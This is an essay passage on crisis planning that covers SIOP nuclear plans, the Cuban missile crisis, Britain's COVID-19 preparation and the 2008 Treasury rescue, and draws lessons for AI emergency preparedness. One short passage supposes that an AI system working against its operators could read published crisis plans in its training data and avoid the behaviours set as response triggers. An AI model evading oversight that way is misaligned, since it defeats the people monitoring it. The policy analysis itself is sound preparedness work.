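The sociologist Lee Clarke made a broader case against such planning in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which examined plans for huge oil spills, evacuations around a nuclear power station and civil defence in a nuclear war. The organisations that wrote these plans had little or no experience of the event and often no realistic way to control it, so they treated it as a larger version of something familiar, for example by comparing flight from a nuclear attack with evacuation before a hurricane. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents". They served mainly to persuade regulators, the public and sometimes the planners themselves that experts could control the danger, so that the risky activity could go on. Oil companies in Alaska had an approved plan for a very large spill when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, but equipment arrived late and crews recovered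 only a small part of the oil.

SIOP-62 fits Clarke's argument only partly. It was secret, so nobody wrote it to calm the public, and the bombers could have carried it out. The fantasy was in what the attack was supposed to achieve. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that it should permit the United States "to prevail", but they had estimated in June that even a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42% of the Soviet Union's strategic forces. A memorandum for Kennedy in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* contained an estimate of 16 million or more American casualties. The planners had calculated flight times to the minute but mostly assumed what the enemy would do, and the same memorandum included the criticism that they had given no real thought to how American and Soviet choices of targets might affect each other.

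Planning for an unknown event does not have to be reassuring. A secret government committee also studied the likely course and consequences of a nuclear war every year. It briefed Kennedy in July 1961, and he may have been reacting to that briefing when he told the Secretary of State, "And we call ourselves the human race", according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*. The committee had to estimate what a war would do to both sides, whereas Power's staff had to show that its plan would work.

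### What earlier planning contributed in Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 offers the best reply to Clarke. The US Atlantic Command already had plans for air strikes on Cuba and an invasion. In early October, about two weeks before American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles there, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Joint Chiefs to prepare for several contingencies, including Soviet offensive weapons on the island. When the crisis came, forces could move quickly, and Kennedy could ask officers who had studied an air strike what it would achieve. They told him they could not promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and kept the other forces ready.

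This is close to what Eisenhower had described. Kennedy did not carry out the plans for an attack, but the planning had given him knowledge of the problem and forces he could use. The plans were also badly wrong. Cuba had about 40,000 Soviet troops, several times the American estimate, and the invasion planners did not know that these troops had nuclear warheads for their short-range weapons.

The Cuban plans were more useful than the SIOP partly because they consisted of operations that US forces had carried out before, such as stopping ships and landing Marines on a beach. Kennedy could also use one part of the plans without the rest. SIOP-63 was in force throughout the crisis, but it included nothing comparable to stopping a single ship and waiting for a reply.

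The Cuban missile crisis did little to change the nuclear plan. On 14 November 1962, less than three weeks after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara instructions for the next version. The Chiefs described the changes as minor and thought a significant departure from SIOP-63 "neither necessary nor desirable", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

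### Crisis plans for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes crisis plans about as detailed as the SIOP for a project that does not yet exist. In this scenario the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. A special division would track rival countries and plan for at least five crises:

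- The project pauses because it has found an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A nuclear-armed rival threatens military action to stop the project.
- China has built AGI first or is about to.
- A foreign state steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.
- People inside the project try to use its AI to seize power.

The proposal outlines a response only for the pause. The United States would tell China about the pause, ideally offer evidence of the danger that China could verify, and begin work towards a treaty. Planning this in detail would expose problems early. For example, evidence that convinced Chinese experts might also help them build the same system, so officials would have to decide beforehand what they could show. The project would also disconnect its data centres from outside networks for security, so the president could not stop the training run remotely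 and would have to give the order through a designated person in the project. A detailed plan would name that person and a deputy, and specify how to reach them at night.

Detailed planning is much less useful when the outcome depends on another government's choices. Planners can work out how long it takes to stop a training run, but not how Chinese leaders would react to news of an American pause. A minute-by-minute plan for the day China builds AGI would probably be a fantasy document. It could also be dangerous if it committed officials to respond before they had checked that China had really built AGI, as Kaysen feared with the bombers.

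The Cuban plans are therefore a better model than the SIOP. Planners could prepare separate measures for an official to combine, and put the most detail into those that resemble what people have done before. A response to stolen weights can draw on experience with computer break-ins and espionage, and a response to a threat of war can draw on past diplomatic crises. There is much less experience to guide a pause forced by an AI system's own behaviour.

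Drills could supply some of the missing experience. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the exercises for CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took to get this intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI project could time its own warnings in the same way and practise stopping real but harmless training runs. Tabletop exercises could test harder decisions, and a library of varied scenarios could keep planners from preparing for only one kind of crisis.

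Forecasts could provide some of the feedback that photographs provide after a bombing raid. The proposal includes a separate team to estimate the risk at each stage of a model's development. If that team also recorded forecasts of what the next model could do, outsiders could compare them with the results every few months. Accurate forecasts of ordinary progress would not prove that the team could foresee a catastrophe, but repeated bad ones would be a reason to distrust its plans.

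Planners need independence as much as practice. Power ran both the planning staff and Strategic Air Command, which would deliver most of the weapons. Admiral Roy Johnson, his deputy from 1962, later said that overkill had helped the command argue for a larger budget. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the crisis planners strictly separate from the people building AGI, who would have a similar interest in exaggerating a rival's progress. The planners' critics would also need protection, including access to the plans and the right to run exercises that the planners could not cancel.

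None of this would show how a rival government would behave, but the two sides could test some of their assumptions together. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment on using seismic measurements to verify limits on nuclear tests. American and Chinese experts could likewise use a harmless AI model to test whether the evidence one side was willing to show would convince the other.

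## An emergency without an enemy: British pandemic plans and COVID-19

Unlike the officers who wrote the American nuclear plan, Britain's pandemic planners had no enemy and could draw on experience of similar emergencies, including the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. They had professional staff in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated planning for civil emergencies, and in the Department of Health, which took the lead on disease. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. By June 2023 its official count of deaths involving COVID-19 had passed 225,000.

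The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, could compel officials to testify and hand over documents. Its first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The report's evidence suggests that planning for the wrong disease was only part of the problem.

### What Britain had prepared

British officials ranked national risks by likelihood and impact, and described each with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario". The 2019 assessment had only two such scenarios for infectious disease. In one, pandemic influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease infected 2,000 people and killed 200. The smaller scenario was based on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and nobody in Britain. COVID-19 fell between the two, as a coronavirus that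 spread on the scale of influenza.

British planners reasonably put influenza at the top of the list. Experts across the Western world thought it the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. But the planners mistakenly assumed that preparing for influenza would cover every other pandemic. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, had already warned that people might read a worst-case scenario as a prediction.

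The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Under its planning assumptions, half the population would have symptoms and 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For the 67 million people in Britain in 2020, that meant about 837,500 deaths. Planners were to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. They thought it almost certainly impossible to contain a new virus, so the government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and rely on voluntary precautions. Officials used the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything" because they believed they could adapt the strategy to other respiratory diseases.

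In October 2016, Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's arrangements for an influenza pandemic. The three-day simulation involved more than 950 participants from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons, and included four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. It opened in the seventh week of a pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. They also noticed that participants relied on their memories of the 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

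### Why officials could not simply begin again

When COVID-19 arrived, the government dropped the 2011 strategy. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, called it "woefully inadequate". On 23 March 2020 the prime minister ordered people to stay at home, a measure officials had no guidelines for. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was "contrived in real time". The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which most people stayed at home for months. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had one.

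The maxim predicts this for plans. But Eisenhower also expected that people who had thrown out a plan would know the problem well enough to start again. Planning can instead prepare people for the wrong problem, as it did in Britain. Officials had spent years working out how hospitals and mortuaries would cope with a disease that nobody could stop. Once ministers decided to try to stop COVID-19, that work was of little help with mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

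Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" did more harm than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had reason to blame the strategy, because he had been responsible for it for about 18 months before the pandemic. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. Whitty added that a government still needs a practical plan for when prevention fails.

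British officials had a good opportunity to learn about containment. In 2015 South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people to stop an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. The following February, health officials in London ran Exercise Alice, in which a simulated MERS outbreak grew from three patients to 50 cases and 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had managed. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the paper nor the comparison. It also suspended a separate study of quarantine in East Asia during what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". South Korea, meanwhile, had built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories, and in January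 2020 it used them to find and isolate people with COVID-19.

A national contingency plan for SARS would have been relevant, but it may never have existed. From 2008 to 2019, Britain's risk assessments repeatedly mentioned such a plan. The Inquiry asked the government for it and received no UK-wide plan. It did find interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own parts of the response.

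Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the narrow planning by saying that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Hallett has the benefit of hindsight, and no one can be sure that more scenarios would have produced better decisions. But the missing measures were already known. An exercise about SARS in June 2003 had drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border health checks, protective equipment and care homes.

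### Too many bodies and unfinished lessons

The organisations involved in pandemic planning had become "unnecessarily numerous", according to the Inquiry's report, quoted in The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. At ports and airports, for example, duties fell to Public Health England, Border Force, local authorities, the National Health Service and an animal health agency. Until Public Health England reviewed the matter in 2017, no document explained how these bodies should work together. The UK government was responsible for the border, but the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were responsible for their own health measures.

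Plans for testing had a similar gap. Public Health England was to develop a test for a new disease and pass it to laboratories, mainly in the health service. It never planned to run mass testing itself, and it considered a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease a "large scale" outbreak. A separate programme for such diseases had four specialist centres for airborne infections, with eight beds in total. Nobody was responsible for preparing for a new disease that would fill those beds on the first day and keep spreading.

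British ministers had far more power to give orders than the leaders of rival AI companies have over each other. But responsibilities were not settled, and legal authority is not much use to a minister who does not know which body should do the work.

The follow-up to Exercise Cygnus shows how this happened. In February 2017 a ministerial committee agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home and to plan for pandemics with different characteristics. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left both out of its work plan. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Officials in Wales thought they should wait for the UK government to update the 2011 strategy, but it never did. By June 2020 the UK government had not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

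Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took many of the same staff. Hallett accepts that it caused delay but points out that the board was already going to miss its 2018 deadline. As with Eisenhower's executive reserve, officials kept up the paperwork after interest had faded. They continued to run exercises and write reports on them, and later exercises found the same weaknesses.

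### What earlier planning did supply

The board had at least drafted a pandemic bill, which ministers drew on for the Coronavirus Act. The Act went through Parliament in less than a week in March 2020. England's lockdown rules relied on a public health act of 1984. The draft bill and the 1984 act were both still useful in 2020, although nobody had written either with a national lockdown in mind.

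The board had also done some work on managing a large number of deaths, which the old strategy had prepared people to think about. Stocks of protective equipment were a more mixed success. According to Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official, Britain never ran out nationally, but some places had shortages and some staff had to use the wrong kind. Hancock said equipment was hard to get out of the stockpiles quickly.

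The most surprising help came from Operation Yellowhammer. For an emergency that never happened, the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, stockpiled critical medicines, studied essential supply chains and got to know the companies that ran them, all of which it could use in the pandemic. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said that the operation had left the country "match fit". He was defending his own department's record, but staff, stocks and contacts are easier to verify than a general claim of readiness. This is the best British evidence for Eisenhower's view that planning is worth more than the plan, although the same operation had interrupted the pandemic work.

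Britain had practised almost none of the decisions it faced in COVID-19. Exercise Cygnus started too late in its imaginary pandemic for anyone to practise stopping the spread, and no exercise in any of the four UK nations had included mass testing or a lockdown.

Wormald's lesson, that "we were overreliant on plans, period", sounds like half of the maxim. His department now prefers to build flexible capabilities, an approach that defence planners developed for unknown enemies. Hallett agrees about flexibility but would not give up on strategy. She recommends that governments work out in advance what measures are available, what harm each would do, and when each would be proportionate. Flexible capabilities, such as a laboratory network that can process tests for many diseases, don't remove the need to decide whether to close schools.

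### Can anyone measure preparedness?

In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on, among other things, their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. A few months later researchers could compare the scores with how countries fared in a real pandemic.

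Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology and Infection*, found that the scores had little value in predicting how soon countries detected their first case or how many deaths per million they had reported by 1 July 2020. The correlation with deaths was weak (0.31) and positive, so better-rated countries tended to report slightly more deaths. The share of people aged 65 or over was a much better predictor. Abbey and colleagues (2020), in *PLOS ONE*, compared the index with cases, deaths, recoveries and testing in 36 mostly rich countries, and found that it had overrated some of the highest scorers.

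These comparisons had two serious weaknesses. Countries with good laboratories and death records find more of their COVID-19 deaths, so they look worse than countries that miss more of theirs. Rich countries, which tend to score well, have older populations, and the disease was far more dangerous to the old.

Later researchers tried to correct for both problems and reached different answers. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *The Lancet*, used estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusted for age and other factors, and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and outcomes. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, used estimates of excess deaths, which are all deaths above the normal number, whether or not anyone had tested for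 the virus. After they adjusted for age and national income, countries with higher scores had lower death rates. But the result did not hold with the excess-death estimates of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

The adjustments clearly matter, and the early studies do not prove that preparation was useless. The later studies do not show how much it helped, because the answer depends on estimates for countries that kept poor records. Even a reliable correlation would not isolate the effect of planning, since a country may score well thanks to a good health service it would have built anyway.

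The index could not have shown what was wrong in Britain. Hallett suggests that anyone who heard the country was well prepared should have asked "prepared for what?", and that the only true answer was to carry out the 2011 strategy. The list of unfinished lessons from Cygnus was a better guide than the international ranking because, although it covered only one country and one exercise, it set out tasks that officials either had or had not done.

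A preparedness index for AI would have the same reporting problem, with no event like the pandemic to check it against. A frontier developer that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents than a careless one, so if governments judged companies by the number of incidents they reported, they would reward those that monitored their systems less.

### What the missing enemy changes

Unlike a military enemy, a virus cannot study a plan and target its weak points, such as a gap between two government departments. The COVID-19 virus evolved, and some later variants spread faster, but evolution involves no planning. Methods that work against one outbreak are therefore likely to stay useful, and planners can copy them from other countries. Contact tracing and isolation had helped against SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2015, and they helped South Korea again in 2020.

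Planners who have no enemy to hide their weaknesses from can also share their plans widely. British officials mostly did not, and their secrecy mainly kept information from the people who would have had to help. Only eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the association that represents local councils got its report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The association learned of Exercise Alice in 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

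The disadvantage of having no enemy is that no attack marks the start of the emergency. In early 2020 all four governments in the United Kingdom failed to see how serious the threat was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, an account of Hallett's second report. The common belief that Britain was well prepared made this worse. The Inquiry found that by the time officials first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one. Cygnus could not have helped officials recognise the emergency sooner, because the exercise began in the seventh week of its pandemic and participants did not have to decide whether one had started.

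An AI crisis may combine the drawbacks of both situations. If the cause is an accident, such as a fault in widely used AI agents, planners are in much the same position as public health officials, and openness will help them. But a criminal or a hostile state can read a published plan, and so can an AI system working against its operators if the plan is on the internet or in its training data. The system could then avoid the behaviour listed in the plan as a trigger for a response. Governments could reasonably publish who is responsible for what and keep some of their detection methods secret.

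The start of an AI critical period could be at least as hard to recognise as the start of a pandemic. Scientists had published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence by mid-January 2020, so governments knew what to test for. There is no such test for automated AI research. Exercises should therefore begin with the first doubtful signs and make participants decide when to act while waiting another week still looks sensible.

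### How national emergency systems treat AI

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Britain's official risk assessment treats AI as a chronic driver of other risks rather than an acute emergency. The assessment still requires an estimate of each risk's likelihood, looks about two years ahead, and leaves out anything officials judge too unlikely. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these rules exclude the kind of new and uncertain danger that advanced AI could bring.

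Whether a risk is classified as acute or chronic may matter more than the cut-off for likelihood. A department at least has to write a scenario and lead the planning for an acute risk, while a chronic risk can remain a background concern for everyone. In 2019 the cut-off was a chance of 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, and many people who worry about AI would put the chance of a serious emergency well above that. The cut-off was not the reason planners missed COVID-19 either. Government advisers had called a new infectious disease "likely", but the health department described only a small outbreak.

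Likelihood is still a poor basis for ranking AI emergencies, because experts disagree widely about it. Hallett wants planners to give likelihood less weight for every kind of risk and to use a range of scenarios. Since then, Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment has covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time the government had a "red team" look for flaws in it. The assessment could help with an AI emergency whose effects are familiar, such as a long power cut, but it would help less if the urgent question were who could order a data centre to shut down.

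Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, leaves AI incidents to the existing crisis framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that this will not work, because the framework assigns a lead minister and a plan to each listed hazard, and AI is not listed. Officials would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, which the framework defines as a breach of the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. But a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon has breached none of these. The case would fall between two categories, as COVID-19 did in Britain.

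Grundy and Sadler want a separate AI crisis plan that would settle who can restrict a model, isolate an affected system or call on the companies that supply computing power. Officials would meet and rehearse with AI developers and data centre operators before a crisis. They would also set up lines of communication with other governments, especially the United States, since many of the models and companies are abroad. Grundy and Sadler also want the government to check that its law on critical infrastructure covers the main suppliers of AI computing.

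Most of this is sensible preparation that Britain lacked. The British experience also shows the danger of adding another plan and another committee to a crowded system. Hallett recommends that Britain stop putting a single department in charge of emergencies that affect the whole country, and make a committee under the prime minister or deputy prime minister responsible for preparing for them. An AI crisis that disrupted banks, hospitals and power supplies together would be too large for a cyber minister to handle, and probably for an AI minister too.

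China has gone further in bringing AI into its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of every emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI, so an AI company can use the same basic procedure as a flood control office. The guidelines include ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

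Chinese rules for AI currently deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues would extend them to catastrophes by requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which state how a company will test for dangerous abilities and what protective measures it will take if a model reaches a set threshold. These policies would fit into the prevention and monitoring phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. The British strategy focused more on coping with a disaster than on preventing it. Whitty's reply to Hancock applies to both approaches: a country needs to be able to prevent a disaster and to live through one.

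A unified system also depends on someone reporting the first signs. After SARS, China built a computer network that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national officials. The *New York Times* reported in March 2020 that local officials in Wuhan, wary of sending bad news to Beijing, had kept doctors from using it when COVID-19 appeared. Engineers who first notice an AI system behaving dangerously may have similar reasons to wait, especially if a report could delay their company's next model.

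## A crisis among private firms: the US Treasury's 2008 bank rescue plan

In the 2008 financial crisis, the danger was inside private banks and investment firms, as it would be inside private companies in many AI emergencies. The US Treasury wanted to rescue the banks but lacked the money and the legal power. The Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank) could lend to a failing firm but could not give it new capital, and only Congress could change that. Treasury officials had written a plan five months before the worst weeks of the crisis. Their experience is a good test of how useful planning is to people who cannot yet act on it.

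### Ten pages in April

Henry Paulson became Treasury Secretary in the summer of 2006 and told his staff to prepare for a financial shock, according to *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009), a memoir by the Treasury's former assistant secretary for economic policy. The staff considered terrorist attacks, blackouts and the failure of a large financial firm, and broadly outlined a response to each. Paulson also revived a working group in which the heads of the Treasury, the Fed and two market regulators met regularly.

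At first Paulson relied on persuasion. In late 2007 he urged large firms to raise more capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the rescue, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that most resisted, partly because asking investors for money would make them look weak. The Treasury also tried to get three big banks to pool more than $75 billion to buy troubled assets, but the banks could not agree on prices and the scheme never started.

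The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over the weekend of 14 March 2008, and a rival bought it with financing from the Fed. Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, then wrote a memo on what to do if the whole banking system were in danger. It went through more than a dozen versions in discussions with the Fed. On 15 April Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman. It was called the "Break the Glass" plan, after the glass over a fire alarm, and had four main options:

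- Buy the mortgage-related assets that were losing value on banks' books.
- Insure those assets against further losses.
- Buy shares in the banks, to give them new capital.
- Refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers would default.

Economists had estimated that American financial firms would lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and the memo proposed a $500 billion fund. It listed as drawbacks that buying assets would do nothing for homeowners and came with "No guarantee banks will resume lending", according to excerpts in *CNBC* (2013), a blog post about the plan. Kashkari later described the ten-page memo as "No details, just concepts" (McCormick, 2023, *Break the Glass*).

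### Why nobody asked Congress for the powers

All four options needed an act of Congress, and the Treasury did not ask for one that spring. The economy was still growing, and tax rebates meant to support it were only beginning to go out. Swagel thought Congress would approve such a fund only if Paulson and Bernanke could say that the system was about to collapse, by which time it might be too late. Jester and colleagues add that asking could itself have been dangerous. A refusal would have shown investors that Treasury officials were frightened and had no money for a rescue, and might have caused the collapse officials wanted to prevent.

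Congress did grant emergency powers that summer for a narrower problem. On 13 July Paulson asked for authority to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies whose share prices were falling. Congress granted it 17 days later, in a law that let the companies' regulator take control of them without consulting Congress. The regulator did so on 7 September, much sooner than anyone at the Treasury had expected. So Congress would sometimes act before a collapse, but only when the trouble was already visible and involved specific companies.

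### From Lehman's bankruptcy to a law

Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, was close to failure by mid-September. The New York Fed, the part of the central bank that deals with Wall Street, proposed in a planning note that a consortium of private firms meet on and off for up to 48 hours while a team examined Lehman's books. It advised officials to decide beforehand how much they would lend and to keep the figure secret. But nobody would buy Lehman with any realistic amount of government help, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

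Paulson and Bernanke later said they had no authority to save an insolvent firm. Whether Lehman was insolvent is still in dispute. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he still did not know. Bernanke told it that Lehman had a "capital hole". Swagel concedes that the Fed could in principle have lent against Lehman's remaining assets, as it did the next day for the insurer AIG. That would not have saved Lehman, but it might have allowed a more orderly failure.

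The bankruptcy caused losses at a large money market fund, a type of fund savers treated as nearly as safe as a bank account. Investors withdrew roughly $200 billion from these funds between 5 and 19 September, and industrial companies told the Treasury they might not make payroll. At a Fed meeting on 16 September, Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City Fed, complained that officials "tend to react ad hoc during the crisis" and said they needed a programme for intervening in failing firms, according to Better Markets. Bernanke agreed that the country needed clear rules set in advance, American Banker reported.

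Officials stopped the run on money market funds without waiting for Congress. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed the funds with up to $50 billion that it already controlled. It based the guarantee on a reading of an old statute that Wallach's *To the Edge*, a book about law and government in the crisis, calls "fairly far-fetched". But the Treasury had no old statute that it could interpret broadly enough to cover the whole banking system.

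Paulson and Bernanke went to congressional leaders on the evening of 18 September, and two days later the Treasury sent a three-page draft asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. A clause barring courts and agencies from reviewing the Secretary's decisions caused an uproar. The House of Representatives rejected a negotiated version by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8% that day, a loss of more than $1 trillion. The House passed an amended bill on 3 October.

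| Date in 2008 | Step | Days from Lehman's bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Paulson gives Bernanke the memo | 153 before |
| 15 September | Lehman files for bankruptcy | 0 |
| 20 September | Treasury sends Congress its draft | 5 |
| 29 September | House rejects the bill | 14 |
| 3 October | The $700 billion programme becomes law | 18 |
| 13 October | Nine large banks accept government capital | 28 |
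| 26 October | Treasury decides to cancel asset purchases | 41 |
| 12 November | Paulson announces the cancellation | 58 |

Because they lacked these powers, Paulson and Bernanke lost those 18 days and also had to win votes in Congress by telling the country that its economy was in mortal danger. Swagel believes this warning helped frighten families and firms into cutting their spending, though he thinks credit would probably have frozen anyway.

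### From buying assets to buying shares

The law did not calm investors, and the Dow Jones share index fell 18% the following week. The Treasury quickly turned from the memo's first option to its third, which was to buy shares in the banks.

The main reason was that buying a bad asset at a fair price gives a bank cash but no additional capital. The bank gains capital only if the government overpays or the programme raises the asset's price. By contrast, a dollar put directly into a bank's capital can support $8 to $12 of lending, according to Jester and colleagues. On that estimate, the $250 billion that the Treasury set aside for share purchases could support $2 trillion to $3 trillion in lending.

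Buying assets would also have been slow. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and the Treasury had to design auctions to price each one. The first auction might have taken place in December, for a few hundred million dollars. Swagel expected purchases of $5 billion to $10 billion a month after that. Officials thought they needed to buy at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months at that pace.

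The share purchases also needed new terms. Treasury staff had planned to match private investment in each bank, but private investors had stopped putting money in. Between 9 and 13 October, the staff wrote a standard offer instead. The Treasury would buy non-voting shares from any qualifying bank, up to $25 billion each, and the bank would pay a 5% dividend for five years and 9% afterwards. The offer was generous because the government could not force banks to take the money, and it needed healthy banks to join so that taking the money would not identify a bank as weak. The heads of the nine largest banks accepted the offer on 13 October. The government eventually invested about $245 billion in more than 700 institutions.

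The switch damaged trust in the Treasury. Swagel insists that Paulson meant to buy assets and would have got no Republican votes in the House for a plan to buy stakes in banks. But Jester and colleagues report that, while Congress was still debating the bill, Paulson told President Bush that a capital programme would probably be necessary. By early November the Treasury doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money, and officials knew they could not again request money for one purpose and spend it on another.

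### Whether the memo made a difference

Paulson dropped his lead proposal, so the maxim's claim about plans holds for the auctions, but not for the memo as a whole, which also listed the replacement. The New Republic (2009) called the country lucky to have a secretary willing to change course even if it embarrassed him. The memo made changing course easier because Paulson did not have to invent an alternative.

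The best evidence for the planning is the wording of the law. Jester and colleagues had doubts about relying on asset purchases, so they thought it important for the Treasury to get broad authority. The final act let the Secretary buy mortgage-related assets and, after consulting the Fed's chairman, any other financial instrument whose purchase he judged necessary for financial stability. Without that clause, the Treasury might have had to go back to Congress, which had taken 13 days to pass the act.

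Critics thought the Treasury had wasted the time it had to prepare. The economist Luigi Zingales, in a comment published with Swagel's memoir, complained that six months of work after Bear Stearns had produced only a three-page draft law, and compared it to a hurricane plan that starts working two months after the storm. Another commentator, René Stulz, forgave mistakes made during the panic but not the failure to prepare in the year before it. Neither critic accepted a lack of legal power as a full explanation, and Zingales pointed out that the Fed had rescued Bear Stearns on doubtful authority.

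It is also possible that an expert could have written most of the memo in September. Swagel himself describes a familiar playbook for banking crises, which Sweden had followed in the early 1990s. Before the government announced that it would put capital into banks, outside economists were already urging it to, and Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008) gave advice on how to do it. The memo's four main options did not include another important part of the rescue, a government guarantee of new bank debt. Zingales thought it unclear whether the guarantee or the capital had done more to calm the markets.

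The memo's defenders and critics both have reasonable arguments, because they are judging different parts of the preparation. Listing the options took little effort and probably saved some days. Working out the details would have helped more, and most of that work did not need Congress's permission. In June a few specialists could have estimated how many securities the Treasury could buy at auction each month. They would have found that Paulson's favourite option was too slow for a panic, and they would have known this before he promised it to the country. They would have had to work in secret, since a leak might have alarmed investors, but the Treasury had already kept the memo confidential.

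Banking crises recur, so the officials could also draw on knowledge of earlier ones, which served as a kind of doctrine. Bernanke, for example, had spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression. No official will have comparable knowledge in an AI critical period. Options written in advance may therefore be more useful for AI than they were in 2008, when many economists already knew roughly what the options were.

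### Agreements drafted before a crisis

In March 2026 Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that governments should prepare AI agreements before a crisis, because they will have no time to negotiate from scratch during one. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft had been ready for years before it had political support.

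Chatham House wants governments to settle the core of an agreement early, including the main obligations and how to enforce them, and to build the rest from separate parts that they can adapt to the crisis. Governments could draft the text without committing to adopt it, and leave hard questions about sovereignty and cost-sharing until later.

Kigali shows that a draft can survive a long wait, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies because nobody had to sign it within a fortnight. The 2008 law is closer to the conditions Chatham House has in mind, and the postponed questions took up most of its negotiation. Congress and the Treasury quickly agreed on the $700 billion, then argued about executives' pay and what the government should get in return. Congressional staff insisted that the Treasury receive rights to buy shares in any firm that sold it assets, which made bids from different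 firms hard to compare and further delayed the auctions. If a government puts off the difficult clauses of an AI agreement, legislators may end up writing them in a rush, with similar results.

The Treasury could have avoided the fight over court review, which makes it a more hopeful example. Had officials drafted the bill calmly in May, they would not have needed to claim powers that no judge could review. Chatham House recommends emergency powers over AI that take effect automatically when a stated condition is met, with limits set by the courts and strict rules on openness. These powers would let officials demand data quickly and temporarily restrict how a system operates. Legislators would still have to pass such a law in quiet times, which Swagel thought impossible in the spring of 2008.

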